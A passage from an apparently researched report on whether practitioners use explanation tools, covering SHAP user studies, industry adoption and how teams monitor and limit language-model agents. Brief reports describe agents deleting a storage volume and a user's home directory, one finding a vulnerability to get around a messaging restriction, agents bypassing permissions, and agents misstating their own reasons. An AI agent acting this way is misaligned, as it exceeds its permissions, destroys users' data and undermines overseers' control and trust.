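| Explanation Dashboard (interactive, GAM) | 40.9% | 3.3 min |
| What-If Tool (interactive, SHAP) | 41.7% | 4.6 min |

The researchers argue that people settle for an answer that seems good enough, and that clear charts let them reach one sooner. People with charts often picked a wrong answer that looked most obvious on the chart. The comparison group read more documentation and wrote more code. Interactive features were meant to encourage people to think harder, but participants found them tiring and did no better.

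The experiment suggests that people learn more when they have to look for an explanation than when they receive one at the start. It doesn't show that explanations are worse than none, because the comparison group had code for calculating feature importance and could open hints, one of which contained an explanation chart. That group opened about twice as many hints as people with static charts. The gap between the groups was less than one question out of five, and the researchers had deliberately included tempting wrong answers. A busy team might be better off with most of the understanding in a quarter of the time, unless it misses an important error as a result.

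### Catching a model's mistakes

Fraud analysts use explanations differently from data scientists, because they have to decide whether to accept a model's judgement on a particular case. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, several of whom work at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, tested eight versions of SHAP on this kind of task. Thirty-seven people, five of them professional fraud analysts, made 3,735 decisions about cases from five datasets, including real card payments. For some cases they saw the four features SHAP scored highest, and for others no explanation.

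No version of the explanation clearly improved accuracy. The odds of a correct decision with an explanation, divided by the odds without one, ranged from 0.76 to 1.19, and none of these ratios was reliably different from 1. The uncertainty range for the best version's ratio is about 0.8 to 1.7, so a moderate benefit is still possible. Three versions did raise the odds of a higher confidence rating by about half. Participants were much more likely to be wrong when the model's score was wrong, but the published results don't show whether explanations helped in those cases. The study included only five professionals, so it provides little evidence about fraud analysts in particular.

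Other experiments are more favourable. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, with help from a model that was right 60% of the time. When they saw only the model's answer, they corrected 27.5% of its mistakes and accepted 62.5% of its correct answers. With an explanation written by a language model, they accepted 89.2% of the correct answers and corrected 47.5% of the mistakes, which is still fewer than half. That works out to roughly 73% correct answers overall, compared with 49% without explanations. Explanations written by experts helped less.

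Explanations may help people for reasons that have little to do with their content. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed an experiment in which people tried to spot deceptive texts. Highlighting the words that mattered to the model improved their decisions, but so did highlighting random words. Without the random highlights for comparison, the researchers might have credited the explanation method with the whole improvement.

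The LSAT explanations may have worked well because readers could check them. A reader who knows nothing about the model can often tell whether an argument about a logic question holds up. But an analyst can't tell from a SHAP chart for a card payment whether a high score reflects fraud or a flaw in the data. An agent's written reason for a past action, like the reply Crane received, is also hard to check by reading, so an engineer would have to test it against the trace or by running the agent again. None of these experiments involved an agent, and we don't know how often engineers would do so.

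## How companies adopt or abandon explanation tools

The data scientists in these experiments received a trained model, a working tool and a list of questions. In a company, someone has to learn that the tool exists, decide what questions to investigate, connect the tool to the company's data and persuade colleagues to act on the results. Adoption can fail at any of these steps, even if no one misreads the tool's charts.

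### From hearing of a method to using it

*From Discovery to Adoption* (2023) reports a qualitative study of 18 practitioners who worked with text data at a large technology company. Their tasks varied, but they had nearly identical difficulties when they used interpretability methods to analyse models. The researchers trace them to how people formulated the problem, the social nature of the investigations, and a lack of standard practices across teams with different functions.

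Suppose an engineer at such a company maintains a filter that hides abusive comments, and users complain that it also hides harmless ones. The path to a useful explanation might go like this:

1. *Discovery.* The engineer hears that saliency maps can highlight words in a text as well as parts of an image. There are plenty of other methods to choose from, but little evidence about which ones help. According to *Position* (2026), which argues that explainability research needs firmer foundations, about 77% of explainability papers at three leading machine-learning conferences proposed a new method and 11% included a user study.
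2. *Formulating the problem.* A saliency map could show that the word "kill" led the filter to hide "this deadline will kill me". It could not show how many harmless comments the filter hides, which may be what the engineer's manager wants to know.
3. *Investigating with colleagues.* The people who write the moderation policy have to decide whether a joke like this should count as abuse. They may never have seen a saliency map.
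4. *Production.* The filter may run on another team's systems, with its own data formats and release process, so someone has to rebuild the engineer's experiment there and maintain it.

The 18 practitioners described difficulties mainly with the last three steps. Better explanation methods would not remove these difficulties, because they come from how the company works. But all 18 worked for the same company, so they may have had similar difficulties because they shared software and management.

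The researchers also showed early design ideas to seven practitioners. They concluded that even self-reported experts are "perpetual intermediates" who would benefit from regular teaching about the methods while they work. If so, a company can't solve the problem by hiring experienced people or running one training course.

A team can also struggle to choose a tool for measuring data quality because it has not decided what quality means. *Understanding the Dataset Practitioners Behind Large Language Model Development* (2024) interviewed ten people at Google who work with text datasets for language models. They increasingly prioritized data quality but did not agree on what it meant. They also did not appear to have adopted the tools that researchers build for exploring such data.

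### Methods that reached deployment

Companies do adopt some explanation methods. In the organisations that Bhatt and colleagues studied, the most common type was feature importance scores, usually Shapley values, and the most common users were engineers and data scientists checking a model before deployment. Nobody reported deploying a method that explains a model as a whole.

One company used Shapley values to help lenders with credit-risk models. Before launch, the lenders' risk analysts checked the scores to see whether a model relied on the same features as a person would. The company had also tried LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a simple model to slightly altered copies of the input, but found that its explanations conflicted with human intuition. Intuition is a doubtful test of an explanation method, since a faulty model should produce surprising explanations. A sounder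 objection is that LIME's scores can change depending on which altered copies it samples.

Another company used heatmaps, a kind of saliency map, on a system that detects drivers' smiles. The heatmaps helped engineers work out why the system detected smiles that weren't there. The company's detector for raised cheeks turned out to focus on the mouth, because people tend to raise their cheeks when they smile. But the engineers could not combine the heatmaps from 100 million video frames into a general explanation of the system's behavior. Averaging each pixel's scores across frames doesn't make sense, because the same pixel shows something different in every frame, unlike a column in a table, which always means the same thing.

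One company trained separate networks to recognise signs of drowsiness, such as yawns and closed eyes, and fed their outputs into a simple model that engineers could read. EA's developers similarly limited what they had to explain by using a neural network for only one part of a soldier's behaviour.

The clearest failure was at a company that explained insurance prices. It wanted to show customers which past drivers had most affected their premiums, using a method called influence functions. The influence of a past driver $z$ on the prediction for a customer $x$ is

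$$I(z,x) = -\nabla_\theta L(x)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z)$$

Here $L$ is the model's error on one person, $\nabla_\theta L$ is the direction of change in the model's parameters $\theta$ that would increase that error fastest, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average error on the training data. The formula estimates how the error for $x$ would change if $z$ counted slightly more in training.

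A model with 10,000 parameters has an $H$ with 100 million entries. Approximations can avoid storing the whole matrix, but the company still found the calculation too slow to show results to customers. The results would also have been little help to a customer who wanted to know about similar drivers, because many of the influential drivers were outliers who were important for every customer. This can happen when the model fits an unusual driver $z$ badly, which makes $\nabla_\theta L(z)$ large regardless of the customer $x$.

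More than half of the organisations considered influence functions the best way to find influential training data, but only one had deployed them. A survey that asked practitioners which methods they favoured would have greatly overestimated how many used them.

Bhatt and colleagues also found reasons why explanations seldom reached end users. Explanations often differed from what domain experts believed, so some organisations had an expert check them first. Some explanations took too long to compute. Counterfactual explanations could suggest changes that nobody could make. Three organisations worried that explanations might reveal private information about the model or its training data.

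These reasons apply less to engineers, who can usually wait for a result and already have access to the data, so the shortage of explanations for end users is weak evidence about whether developers want them. If anything, the study counts against the idea that practitioners ignore explanation tools, at least for models that make one prediction at a time and among organisations interested in the subject.

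### Agreement between colleagues

Explanations meant for engineers often have to convince other people too. Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) interviewed 22 industry practitioners for *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*. They divided the people around a model into builders, who develop it; breakers, who check whether it behaves acceptably; and consumers, who use its output. The practitioners often wanted interpretability to build trust between engineers and other teams, as well as trust in the model.

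People pass on much of what they know about a model when one team hands it over to another. The receiving team has expectations about the model's behaviour but may not check them against what it actually does. Some participants told Hong and colleagues about bugs that surfaced unexpectedly after deployment. The researchers suggest that charting the receiving team's expectations could expose such bugs earlier.

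The choice of explanation depends partly on what colleagues can read. If data scientists misread SHAP charts, a chart is unlikely to settle a disagreement between an engineer and a loan officer. Teams that build game characters or robots have an advantage because an engineer, a designer and a tester can all watch the same recording and point to the moment when something goes wrong.

### News organisations without explanation algorithms

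News organisations also depend on agreement between engineers and other staff. *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (Kareem, Willemsen and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 15 engineers, data scientists and product staff at nine news organisations, including the BBC, *Der Spiegel* and the *Los Angeles Times*. Seven of the nine personalised their recommendations to some extent.

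The interviewers asked participants how they tried to understand their models, how familiar they were with explainable AI, and whether they had considered using its tools. No news organisation said it used explainability or interpretability algorithms for any purpose. The studies of game studios and robotics companies did not report answers to such direct questions.

Participants had simpler ways to find out why a recommendation looked wrong. One checked the model's output for a few users by hand. Another looked at the past behaviour of a reader and of the most similar readers. A third converted all the model's scores to a scale from 0 to 1 so that colleagues in IT could recognise a high score.

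Three organisations had internal dashboards for monitoring recommendations and discussing them with editors. At one, engineers showed editors the recommendations in custom visualisation tools, which helped reveal unsuitable pairings. That organisation's recommender had once linked an article about arson attacks at a New York synagogue to one about Holocaust Memorial Day. An explanation method might have shown which features the articles shared, but an editor had to judge that the link could be inappropriate.

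Some participants were satisfied with manual checks. One member of a product team doubted that these checks caught everything that could go wrong, and said it would be great to know of a method that did. Another participant had tried using a chatbot for debugging and found that its mistakes wasted more time than it saved.

Some of these organisations may have used explanation algorithms after all, because five of the participants worked in product teams and might not have known everything the engineers used. When discussing feature scores, one of the five said that the engineers "probably use everything". Many participants also took explainable AI to mean messages for readers, like the reasons Netflix gives for suggesting a film, so some of their scepticism was about those messages rather than explanation algorithms. Nobody described trying an explanation algorithm and giving it up, so most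 of these organisations had probably never tried one.

### Has adoption grown since 2023?

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, August 2026) gives a more favourable picture. It reviews 161 studies of industry practitioners published up to August 2025. The studies covered fairness, privacy and safety as well as explainability.

Studies before 2022 found that practitioners knew little about toolkits for measuring fairness or interpreting models. According to the review, practitioners have used such toolkits in their daily work since 2023 and have customised SHAP and LIME to show the features that matter to their stakeholders. More organisations set explicit goals for explainability, and companies in healthcare and finance more often assign people to design explanations.

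These studies are the strongest evidence that practitioners outside research labs do use explanation tools. They come from many research teams and reach similar conclusions. Findings from 2020 alone are not enough to describe industry in 2026.

The review counts something as adopted if participants say that they or their organisations use it. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews, three used contextual inquiry and two ran controlled experiments. Deng and colleagues do not estimate what share of practitioners use an explanation tool, how often they open it, or whether it has helped them repair anything. Some of the toolkits they name, such as Microsoft's Fairlearn, are mainly for checking whether a model treats groups of people differently, so a team can use one regularly without asking why the model made a particular decision.

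The mix of people interviewed may also have changed. Suppose half of the specialists in responsible AI use SHAP, a tenth of other developers do, and these shares stay constant. An early study of 20 other developers would find about two users, while a later study of 20 specialists would find about ten. Companies created more specialist jobs during these years, which could account for part of the trend. One study in the review avoided this problem by interviewing the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. The practitioners thought people had come to take AI ethics more seriously, but that doesn't show how many used explanation tools.

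The review's main example of customised SHAP and LIME, *How do ML practitioners perceive explainability?* (Habiba, Habib and colleagues, 2024), shows that "adoption" can mean quite limited use. The researchers interviewed 14 practitioners at 11 companies, nine of them German, and concluded that practitioners frequently use SHAP and LIME. But in their account of individual participants, four or five used Shapley values and only one mentioned LIME. They list eight of the 14 as having no standard practices for explainability, although two of these eight mentioned SHAP elsewhere in the interview.

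Some companies customised explanation tools partly because the tools did not meet their needs, so customisation was not always a sign of progress. One participant, who built custom dashboards for different audiences, complained that explanations often required custom work because no ready-made solution existed. Seven participants mentioned the lack of standard approaches as a problem.

Surveys of people who already use explanation methods can't show how common those methods are. *Position* surveyed 43 researchers and practitioners, all of whom used methods that explain a finished model, models simple enough to read directly, or both. Half of the 18 who used simple models used nothing else. These results give some evidence of what users choose, but the survey included no non-users for comparison.

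Explanation tools have probably become more common in companies that face regulation or employ specialists, but nobody has measured by how much. The news organisations don't contradict this, since regulators and customers put less pressure on them to explain a list of articles than on a bank to explain a refused loan.

### Does any of this adoption concern agents?

Deng and colleagues note that most of the studies they reviewed concern predictive models or traditional machine learning, and that research on generative AI in industry is still scarce. They discuss conversational agents mainly to report what is missing. Practitioners want tools that can evaluate a whole dialogue, which standard fairness libraries don't offer because they were designed for classifiers. For autonomous vehicles, the review mentions a need for tests based on driving scenarios.

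One participant in the study by Habiba and colleagues, a chief architect at a company that supplies AI for autonomous driving, had no standard practices for explainability. Another, an AI safety expert in the car industry, thought that explaining a system's inner workings could overwhelm its users, and suggested giving them measures of robustness and performance that they could understand. The expert also used pilot tests, which is close to how EA's developers judge a goalkeeper.

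Two people can't represent the car industry, but the growth in adoption that the review describes consists almost entirely of people explaining single predictions.

### What gets in the way

Across these studies, the obstacles to using explanation tools are lack of time, lack of skill, difficulty integrating the tools, unclear goals, and the lack of anyone who requires the work.

How much time a team has for explanation tools depends partly on its staff. A data scientist at one news organisation told Kareem and colleagues that the team had four people and no specialist, because it needed generalists who could change the product. Others prioritised improving the current recommender. Three of the 14 practitioners in the study by Habiba and colleagues mentioned limited resources, such as the computing power needed to explain a large system's decisions in real time.

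The problem is probably worse in small companies. *Machine Learning Practices Outside Big Tech* (2021) studied practitioners at startups, public services and companies outside the technology industry, and described how limited resources make responsible development harder. Deng and colleagues found that startups struggle more with responsible development than large companies, which can afford dedicated teams. A firm like PocketOS, which runs an agent that someone else built, has even less reason to employ a person who understands explanation methods.

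Lack of skill is among the most widely reported obstacles. More than 120 of the 161 studies in the review found that the people responsible for this kind of work often lacked expertise or training. Some of the missing skill is technical, as the experiments with SHAP showed. But ten of the 14 practitioners in the study by Habiba and colleagues also had trouble communicating with people without a technical background, so training them to read charts would not be enough. Expertise may not increase use either, since several of the experts studied by Naqvi and colleagues responded to odd SHAP charts by distrusting SHAP.

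Explanation tools can be hard to fit into a company's existing software. To explain a past decision, an engineer generally needs the version of the model that made it and the exact input it received, and some methods also need the training data. Many companies keep these in different places. Many participants in Hong and colleagues' study worried about fitting interpretability tools into their workflows and their company's infrastructure. At the news organisations, eight of the 15 participants named data, backend systems or infrastructure as a major difficulty in their work generally. One organisation had bought its recommender from outside, and a member of its data science team said the infrastructure made the system hard to debug.

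A team that has the time, skill and infrastructure may still not know what it wants an explanation for. Bhatt and colleagues found that organisations lacked a way to decide this. One research scientist said that senior managers strongly promoted explainability, and in some organisations it had become a box to tick. Bhatt and colleagues recommend identifying who will read the explanation, asking what they need from it, and deciding what they will do afterwards. A reader might use it for a single check or to say how the model should change. One participant in the study by Habiba and colleagues found it hard even to determine who the audience was.

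In interviews with Fiddler Labs, data scientists who had no explanation tools said they wanted to know why a model did badly on certain inputs, which features they could drop, and whether changes in the incoming data affected the features that mattered most. Someone who starts with a problem like these can tell whether a tool has helped. They can also see when a simpler method would be enough, such as removing a feature and measuring the model's accuracy again.

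Finally, often no one insists on explanation work. A member of one news organisation's engineering team recalled that only one person, a student, had asked about the recommender in the year after its release. At another organisation, staff discussed explanations for readers about twice a year, and a data scientist there was not convinced that readers wanted them. More than 120 studies in the review mention that companies give responsible AI a lower priority than other AI development.

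In finance, by contrast, data scientists told Bhatt and colleagues that every deployed model had to pass an internal audit because of regulation, and they saw explanations as a way to show that a model was sound. In interviews by Habiba and colleagues, three of the four participants who said that the law required explainability also used SHAP, compared with one or two of the other ten. The sample is tiny, but the result fits the review's finding that regulation and customer demand help practitioners win support for explainability work.

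A requirement can remove some of the other obstacles by giving a team a reason to set aside time and a specific reader to satisfy, but it may not produce a tool that helps engineers. Deng and colleagues warn that companies can set up reviews and write documents to satisfy a regulator while changing little about how they build models. A bank's auditor and an engineer with a faulty model may both ask for feature scores, but the auditor may need only a complete report, while the engineer has to find the fault.

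For an agent, a company can also insist on good behaviour without asking for an explanation, as EA does with its goalkeepers.

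## How teams check language-model agents in production

Teams that build language-model agents for real users also tend to check their agents' output and limit what the agents can do. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account of these teams in *Measuring Agents in Production*. Between April and November 2025, the researchers interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners about why they built agents, how they built and evaluated them, and what they found difficult.

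### The teams and the survey

The researchers recruited interviewees first from teams they knew at large technology companies, then from other industries, company sizes and regions, partly through referrals and events for agent developers. All 20 agents had real users; 14 were in production and six were in pilots. Their tasks included processing insurance claims, converting old code and diagnosing outages in online services. Fifteen came from established organisations and five from startups.

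The researchers advertised the survey at a conference and a meetup about agents, in an online course and on social media. Only 111 of the 306 respondents said what stage their system had reached, and the main results cover the 86 whose systems were in production or a pilot. Every question was optional. Far fewer people answered the questions about evaluation methods and priorities, because these came in a second part that respondents could decline.

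| Finding | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Uses a closed model | 17 of 20 | Interviews |
| Does not fine-tune the model | 14 of 20 | Interviews |
| Follows a fixed workflow | 16 of 20 | Interviews |
| Has no benchmark set | 15 of 20 | Interviews |
| Serves people rather than other software | 92.5% of 67 | Survey |
| Runs at most 10 steps before a person intervenes | 68% of 60 | Survey |
| Uses human checks | 74% of 31 | Survey |
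| Uses another model to check outputs | 52% of 31 | Survey |

The 31 people who answered the question about evaluation follow events about agents and had volunteered for extra questions, so they may take evaluation more seriously than most. If they were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the share with human checks would be about 55% to 88%.

Pan and colleagues asked respondents to select every method that gave them confidence in their agent's outputs. The answers can't show which method a team relied on most, so they don't support the paper's statement that 74% depend "primarily" on human evaluation. The human methods included expert review, checking citations by hand, and red teaming, in which people try to make the system fail. A team that did some red teaming before launch could count towards the 74% even if nobody had looked at an output since.

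The 52% also covers a broader category than LLM-as-a-judge, in which a language model grades another system's output. The researchers describe the figure as the share using that method, but it was one of six model-based options in the questionnaire. About 12 of the 16 respondents in this group also used human checks.

### What a team can change

Seventeen of the 20 interviewed teams used closed models, whose providers don't release the weights, so these teams could not read activations. Ten named Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT models, which were among the strongest available. Teams chose a model by trying it on their own task, and considered its running cost negligible compared with that of the medical staff or senior engineers whose time it saved. The three teams with open-weight models chose them for specific reasons, such as a very large volume of work or rules against sharing sensitive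 data.

Teams avoided fine-tuning because it took a lot of effort and they would have to repeat it whenever the underlying model changed. Even without fine-tuning, an upgrade could break an agent whose prompts and tests depended on the old model's behaviour, so some teams kept an older model running alongside the new one.

Most teams can change only the prompt, the tools, the order of the steps or the choice of model, so an explanation is useful to them only if it points to one of these. Suppose an analysis of a model's activations showed that a group of features made an AI agent overlook exclusions in an insurance policy. The team could not edit those features. It would probably add a sentence about exclusions to the prompt, which an expert who noticed the mistake could have suggested without the analysis.

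### An agent for insurance approvals

One of the 20 teams built an agent that prepares requests for insurance approval on behalf of clinicians. For every request, the agent looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. It works autonomously within each stage, but the team has fixed the stages and their objectives.

A judge model scores its confidence in each of the agent's responses. The team sends experts the low-confidence cases and a random sample of the high-confidence ones. The agent assists nurses, who know enough to interpret its output. It can take several minutes per request because a person would need far longer.

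The random sample matters because the judge can be confident and wrong. Suppose the agent handles 1,000 requests and makes mistakes in 60. The judge marks 200 requests as low-confidence, including 45 of the mistakes, and experts review all 200. They also review 40 of the other 800 requests, which contain the remaining 15 mistakes. On average, this sample will catch fewer than one of the 15, and almost half the time it will contain none at all. The team could easily conclude that the judge was reliable. (The numbers are invented, as Pan and colleagues don't report the team's error rates or how many cases it samples.)

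The team may not learn about a missed mistake until an approval is delayed or someone loses money. It also couldn't download a set of test cases, because public data are scarce in regulated fields, so experts spent months collecting and labelling examples. Many of the other teams had similar problems, and 15 of the 20 had no benchmark set (a fixed collection of tasks with expected outputs). They compared versions of the agent on live users, collected feedback and monitored the agent in production.

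When an expert finds a mistake, the fixed sequence helps the team locate it. If the agent looked up the right policy but misjudged medical necessity, the team can examine the prompt and documents for that stage. The team still has to find out what was wrong with them, but it doesn't have to examine the rest of the agent.

### Limits in place of explanations

Other teams imposed stricter limits. Six gave their agents read-only access to data. One of these agents investigates outages and proposes a plan, which engineers carry out. Three teams ran agents in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system, and one of these teams merged the agent's code only after automatic checks. Another team put its own interface between the agent and the production tools. One gave each agent the same permissions as the person using it, but found that the agent could get around them when tools and documents had conflicting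 permissions.

Limiting the number of steps also makes an agent more reliable. If each step succeeds independently with probability $p$, a run of $n$ steps succeeds with probability $p^n$. With $p = 0.98$, a run succeeds 92% of the time for four steps, 82% for ten and 36% for fifty. Real steps aren't independent, because an agent can correct an earlier mistake or build on it, but longer runs generally offer more opportunities to fail. In the survey, 47% of the 60 systems could run no more than four steps before they needed a person. The limits were generally looser when the researchers included prototypes and research systems.

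Pan and colleagues conclude that teams achieve reliability mainly through the design of the whole system. They don't discuss what this means for explanations, but their findings suggest that limiting what an agent can do reduces the need to explain its decisions. A short, fixed sequence of steps leaves fewer places to look for a fault. If an agent can only read data, the worst result of a poor decision may be a bad recommendation. A person who reviews that recommendation can reject it without knowing why the agent made it.

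The PocketOS case supports this argument, because read-only access would have prevented the deletion whatever the model's reasons were.

When a reviewer rejects a bad recommendation, the agent can still make the same mistake again. If this happens often, the team has to find the cause or keep paying for reviews. Teams that limit their agents also deliberately give up some of what the agents could do. Before removing a limit, a team needs a reason to believe the agent will behave well without it.

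The researchers call for better runtime monitoring and failure detection, which suggests that limits have not solved the problem. Seven of the 20 teams relied on expert review because their tests did not yet cover enough cases. Five found that agents made more mistakes as tasks became more complex, especially when combining different kinds of data.

A monitor only has to detect that a run is going wrong, not explain the agent's decision. For example, a rule could block any command that deletes a storage volume, and a judge model could flag a claim that contradicts a patient's records. Teams with access to activations could also use probes as monitors. The call for monitoring is therefore good evidence that teams need help detecting failures, but weaker evidence that they want explanations.

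### What the questionnaire left out

The survey's 47 questions don't cover whether teams use interpretability tools. The closest option among the listed evaluation methods is "internal confidence estimation", for example from the probabilities a model assigns to its words. This uses information from the model but doesn't explain why the model produced an answer.

Interpretability appears in a question that asked respondents to rank five categories by their importance for development and deployment. One category, "Transparency and Governance", combined explainability and interpretability with fairness and accountability. One of the 29 respondents ranked it first, while 11 chose technical performance, which included reliability and speed.

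The ranking suggests that interpretability was rarely the top priority, but we can't tell how people would have ranked it on its own. An engineer might also want explanations to improve reliability, and would then have ranked technical performance first. Pan and colleagues interpret the ranking as a list of the hardest challenges, although the question was about importance.

The interview outline was more open and included a question about the tools and techniques teams used to ensure that an agent met its objectives. A team could have mentioned an interpretability tool, but the paper doesn't report that any did. However, the interviewers had 11 topics to cover in 30 to 90 minutes, and the paper concentrates on recurring themes, so it might omit a tool that one team used occasionally.

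The lack of any mention of interpretability tools therefore doesn't show that any of the 20 teams tried one and rejected it, or even that none used one. The figure for closed models is more informative, because most of the teams used such models and so couldn't use tools that read activations. They could still have used methods such as Horovicz's, which need only inputs and outputs, but nobody asked the teams about those.

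### Scores without causes

Other interviews suggest that many teams do need to know why their systems fail. For *Results-Actionability Gap*, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who worked on language-model products, most of which relied on models accessed through a provider. Seventeen participants had trouble turning evaluation results into improvements.

One team tested a chatbot with a user who found it patronising. The developers accepted the criticism but didn't know whether to change the prompt, the chatbot's persona or the length of its answers. Another participant asked colleagues what they would do if the product scored 0.5 for groundedness, a measure of how well the documents it retrieves support its answers. The best answer was to monitor for trends.

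Finding the cause of a problem was difficult partly because many components of a product can produce the same symptom. A wrong answer might come from the retrieval system, the prompt, the model's settings or a combination of these. One participant said that finding the cause could require a separate set of tests. Another thought it was sometimes easier to start again.

These teams needed explanations of the whole product, so analyzing the language model alone might not have helped much. To test whether retrieval is at fault, for example, a developer can give the model the correct document by hand. If the answer is right, the retrieval system probably failed to supply the document. If the answer is still wrong, the developer can try a different prompt or model. The experiment is simple, but the developer may need to repeat each test several times because the same model can give different answers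 to the same question.

The interviews took place between February and May 2025, and the products included chatbots, summarisers and search tools. Only four of the 19 participants were software engineers, so some of the others may have had more trouble tracing a fault than a specialist would. The interviewers asked about evaluation in general, so the results show that teams lacked a way to find causes, but not that they had considered using an interpretability tool.

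### Reasoning traces that developers skip

Coding agents already write out their reasoning as they work, which looks like an explanation. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 about how they supervised such agents. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

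Most of the developers never deliberately read the agent's reasoning while it worked. "I don't care what it does in between," one said. They put more effort into agreeing on a plan beforehand and reviewing the result afterwards. Several treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One developer found that correcting an agent after it went off course didn't work, so they would stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. EA's developers do something similar when they retrain a goalkeeper.

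These developers could read the agent's reasoning traces at no extra cost and without special skills, so cost and access don't explain why they skipped them. They had some good reasons. One developer estimated that the agent was wrong about its own reasons 10% of the time, and said it sounded confident even then. Tests were also quicker to check and showed more directly whether the code worked.

Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that small tasks were another reason. The developers divided their work into small pieces, so the agent finished quickly and they could judge the result without following every step. This fits the argument about limits, since limiting the agent's task made its reasoning less useful to read.

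The checks that teams use instead of interpretability tools can fail too. An agent may not follow the plan it wrote, and tests can miss the faults that matter most. Some developers trusted an agent more when they didn't know the programming language or library it was using, which is when they were least able to catch a mistake.

### Longer runs in 2026

None of the newer studies counted steps the way Pan and colleagues did, so we can't measure how much more autonomy companies now allow. In software engineering, at least, some agents run far beyond ten steps. For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), Lyu, Williams and colleagues interviewed 20 builders of software-engineering agents between February and May 2026, and then surveyed 80 others. Fifteen of the interviewees worked for large technology companies. One interviewee described an agent that spent almost an hour writing scripts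 until it found a vulnerability and got around a restriction on broadcasting messages. Another described a system that started several thousand subagents, which lost track of their instructions and deleted a user's home directory.

Human checking becomes harder as agents produce more. One interviewee said that a week's code changes used to be a few hundred lines and could now be 10,000 or 20,000. People had started to give up reading them. Some developers asked an AI agent to diagnose and repair bugs in code they didn't understand, then ran tests to check that everything still worked. Of the survey respondents, 54% rated this as effective, the lowest share for any of the 12 practices.

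Automatic evaluation could take over some of this work, but 18 of the 20 interviewees had no automatic measure they could trust. Tests might reject a solution that is better than the one the test writers had imagined, or miss problems such as code that is hard to maintain. Results also varied by chance. If an agent has a 70% chance of completing each of 100 tasks, its scores on two runs would differ by about five percentage points on average, so a team couldn't be sure that a five-point drop came from its latest change.

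The drop might also come from a provider updating its model. Interviewees reported that these updates could make an agent better or worse even when they hadn't changed its code, prompts or tools. An explanation of the old model's behaviour might not apply to the new one, just as an explanation of EA's goalkeeper can become outdated after retraining.

The builders' main response to these problems was more evaluation. One said that because an agent is a black box, "you must have strict evaluation to steer downstream optimization". An interpretability researcher might instead try to study the model's internals. Five of the 20 builders worked on training models and probably had access to weights. Lyu and colleagues don't mention any use of interpretability tools, but their paper details only 11 of their 52 findings, so the omission is weak evidence that nobody used them.

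About 81% of survey respondents also considered it effective to enforce important restrictions outside the prompt, for example by intercepting tool calls, limiting access or requiring a person's approval. These restrictions still apply if an agent forgets or ignores an instruction in its prompt, though the agent might find a way around them.

Many companies still allow agents only limited autonomy. For *Agentic AI in Industry* (2026), Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson interviewed 16 practitioners at 12 companies about how they used AI in software development. Seven companies had only assistants in production, four gave agents specific tasks such as reviewing code, and one had several agents that delegated work to each other under human direction. None let agents build whole systems by themselves. At four of the companies, experiments had gone further than production use.

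One company in a safety-regulated field had an experimental group of agents that broke down possible malfunctions, rated their severity and drew up a table of requirements. A person made the final evaluation. But the company couldn't use the system for safety-related work, because that required documentation of the limits of the system's behaviour, and the system's outputs could vary from run to run. A participant explained that engineers in such fields need to know a tool's bugs and weaknesses before they rely on it.

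In this case, the agents were limited in what they could do, but the company still kept the system out of production, partly because it did not understand them well enough. It needed evidence about how the system behaves across many situations, which an explanation of a single decision would not have provided. An interpretability tool might add to that evidence if it revealed a general weakness that tests had missed.

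Smaller companies may have less evidence of any kind. For *AlphaEval*, a benchmark built from companies' real tasks, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) invited 50 businesses linked to a startup accelerator to take a survey. Twenty-seven responded in December 2025 and January 2026, including eight that had not yet launched commercially. Only three had structured test data with automatic evaluation, and seven had no explicit evaluation criteria. At 19 companies, developers did the testing alongside their other work. Seventeen had little confidence that a new model or prompt improved their product, and two had none.

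When the companies described their needs in their own words, the most prominent theme was an automated evaluation platform that would locate problems and recommend what to change next. Lu and colleagues were developing an evaluation framework, so companies that wanted one may have been more likely to respond.

The cause of an agent's problem may lie outside the model. In one benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 64 out of 100 in Anthropic's Claude Code and 53 in OpenAI's Codex. The two products gave the model different instructions, tools and ways of managing information. To explain the difference in scores, an engineer would need to compare what the model received and did at each step in both products, and could start with their traces.

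## What a debugging tool for multi-agent workflows changed

Traces are harder to read when several agents share a task. Each agent has its own prompt and role and passes its output on, so a mistake by the first agent may only become visible in the work of the last. In *XAgen*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026), from Adobe and two academic institutions, describe a tool for finding and correcting such mistakes. They released a first version of the paper in December 2025. XAgen reorganises an agent system's logs and adds a judge model's verdicts. The researchers call it an explainability tool, although it doesn't read activations.

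### Twelve practitioners at one company

Before designing XAgen, the researchers interviewed 12 practitioners from their own organisation: seven developers, two research scientists, an engineering manager and two domain experts with little AI expertise. Each described a real project that used agents and what made those agents hard to understand and debug.

All 12 mentioned a steep learning curve. One had struggled to get the software running on their own computer. Another estimated that "somebody will have to spend one week to install, to onboard". The paper doesn't specify which software this person meant, so the week may include learning an agent framework as well as a debugging tool.

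Participants also couldn't interrupt a workflow once it had started. One participant sometimes waited ten minutes to check a single fix. Another complained that outputs varied too much to reproduce a bad one.

Participants also didn't always know which agent had caused a failure. One asked how to divide the credit among three agents that worked in a loop. Another participant's team used ordinary code to edit each agent's output before passing it on, and had to keep checking whether errors came from the agent or the code. Several wanted to stop a run partway and inspect it, much as robotics engineers inspect recorded messages.

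Participants also mentioned company restrictions that a better interface would not remove, such as the need for legal approval when a commercial tool handles user data.

### What observability tools record

Commercial observability tools can already sort a trace by agent. AgentOps' *Core Concepts* describes a hierarchy in which a session contains agents, each agent has operations, and each operation contains calls to models and tools. Langfuse records similar steps, shows quality, cost and latency on dashboards, and can alert a team when one of these crosses a threshold.

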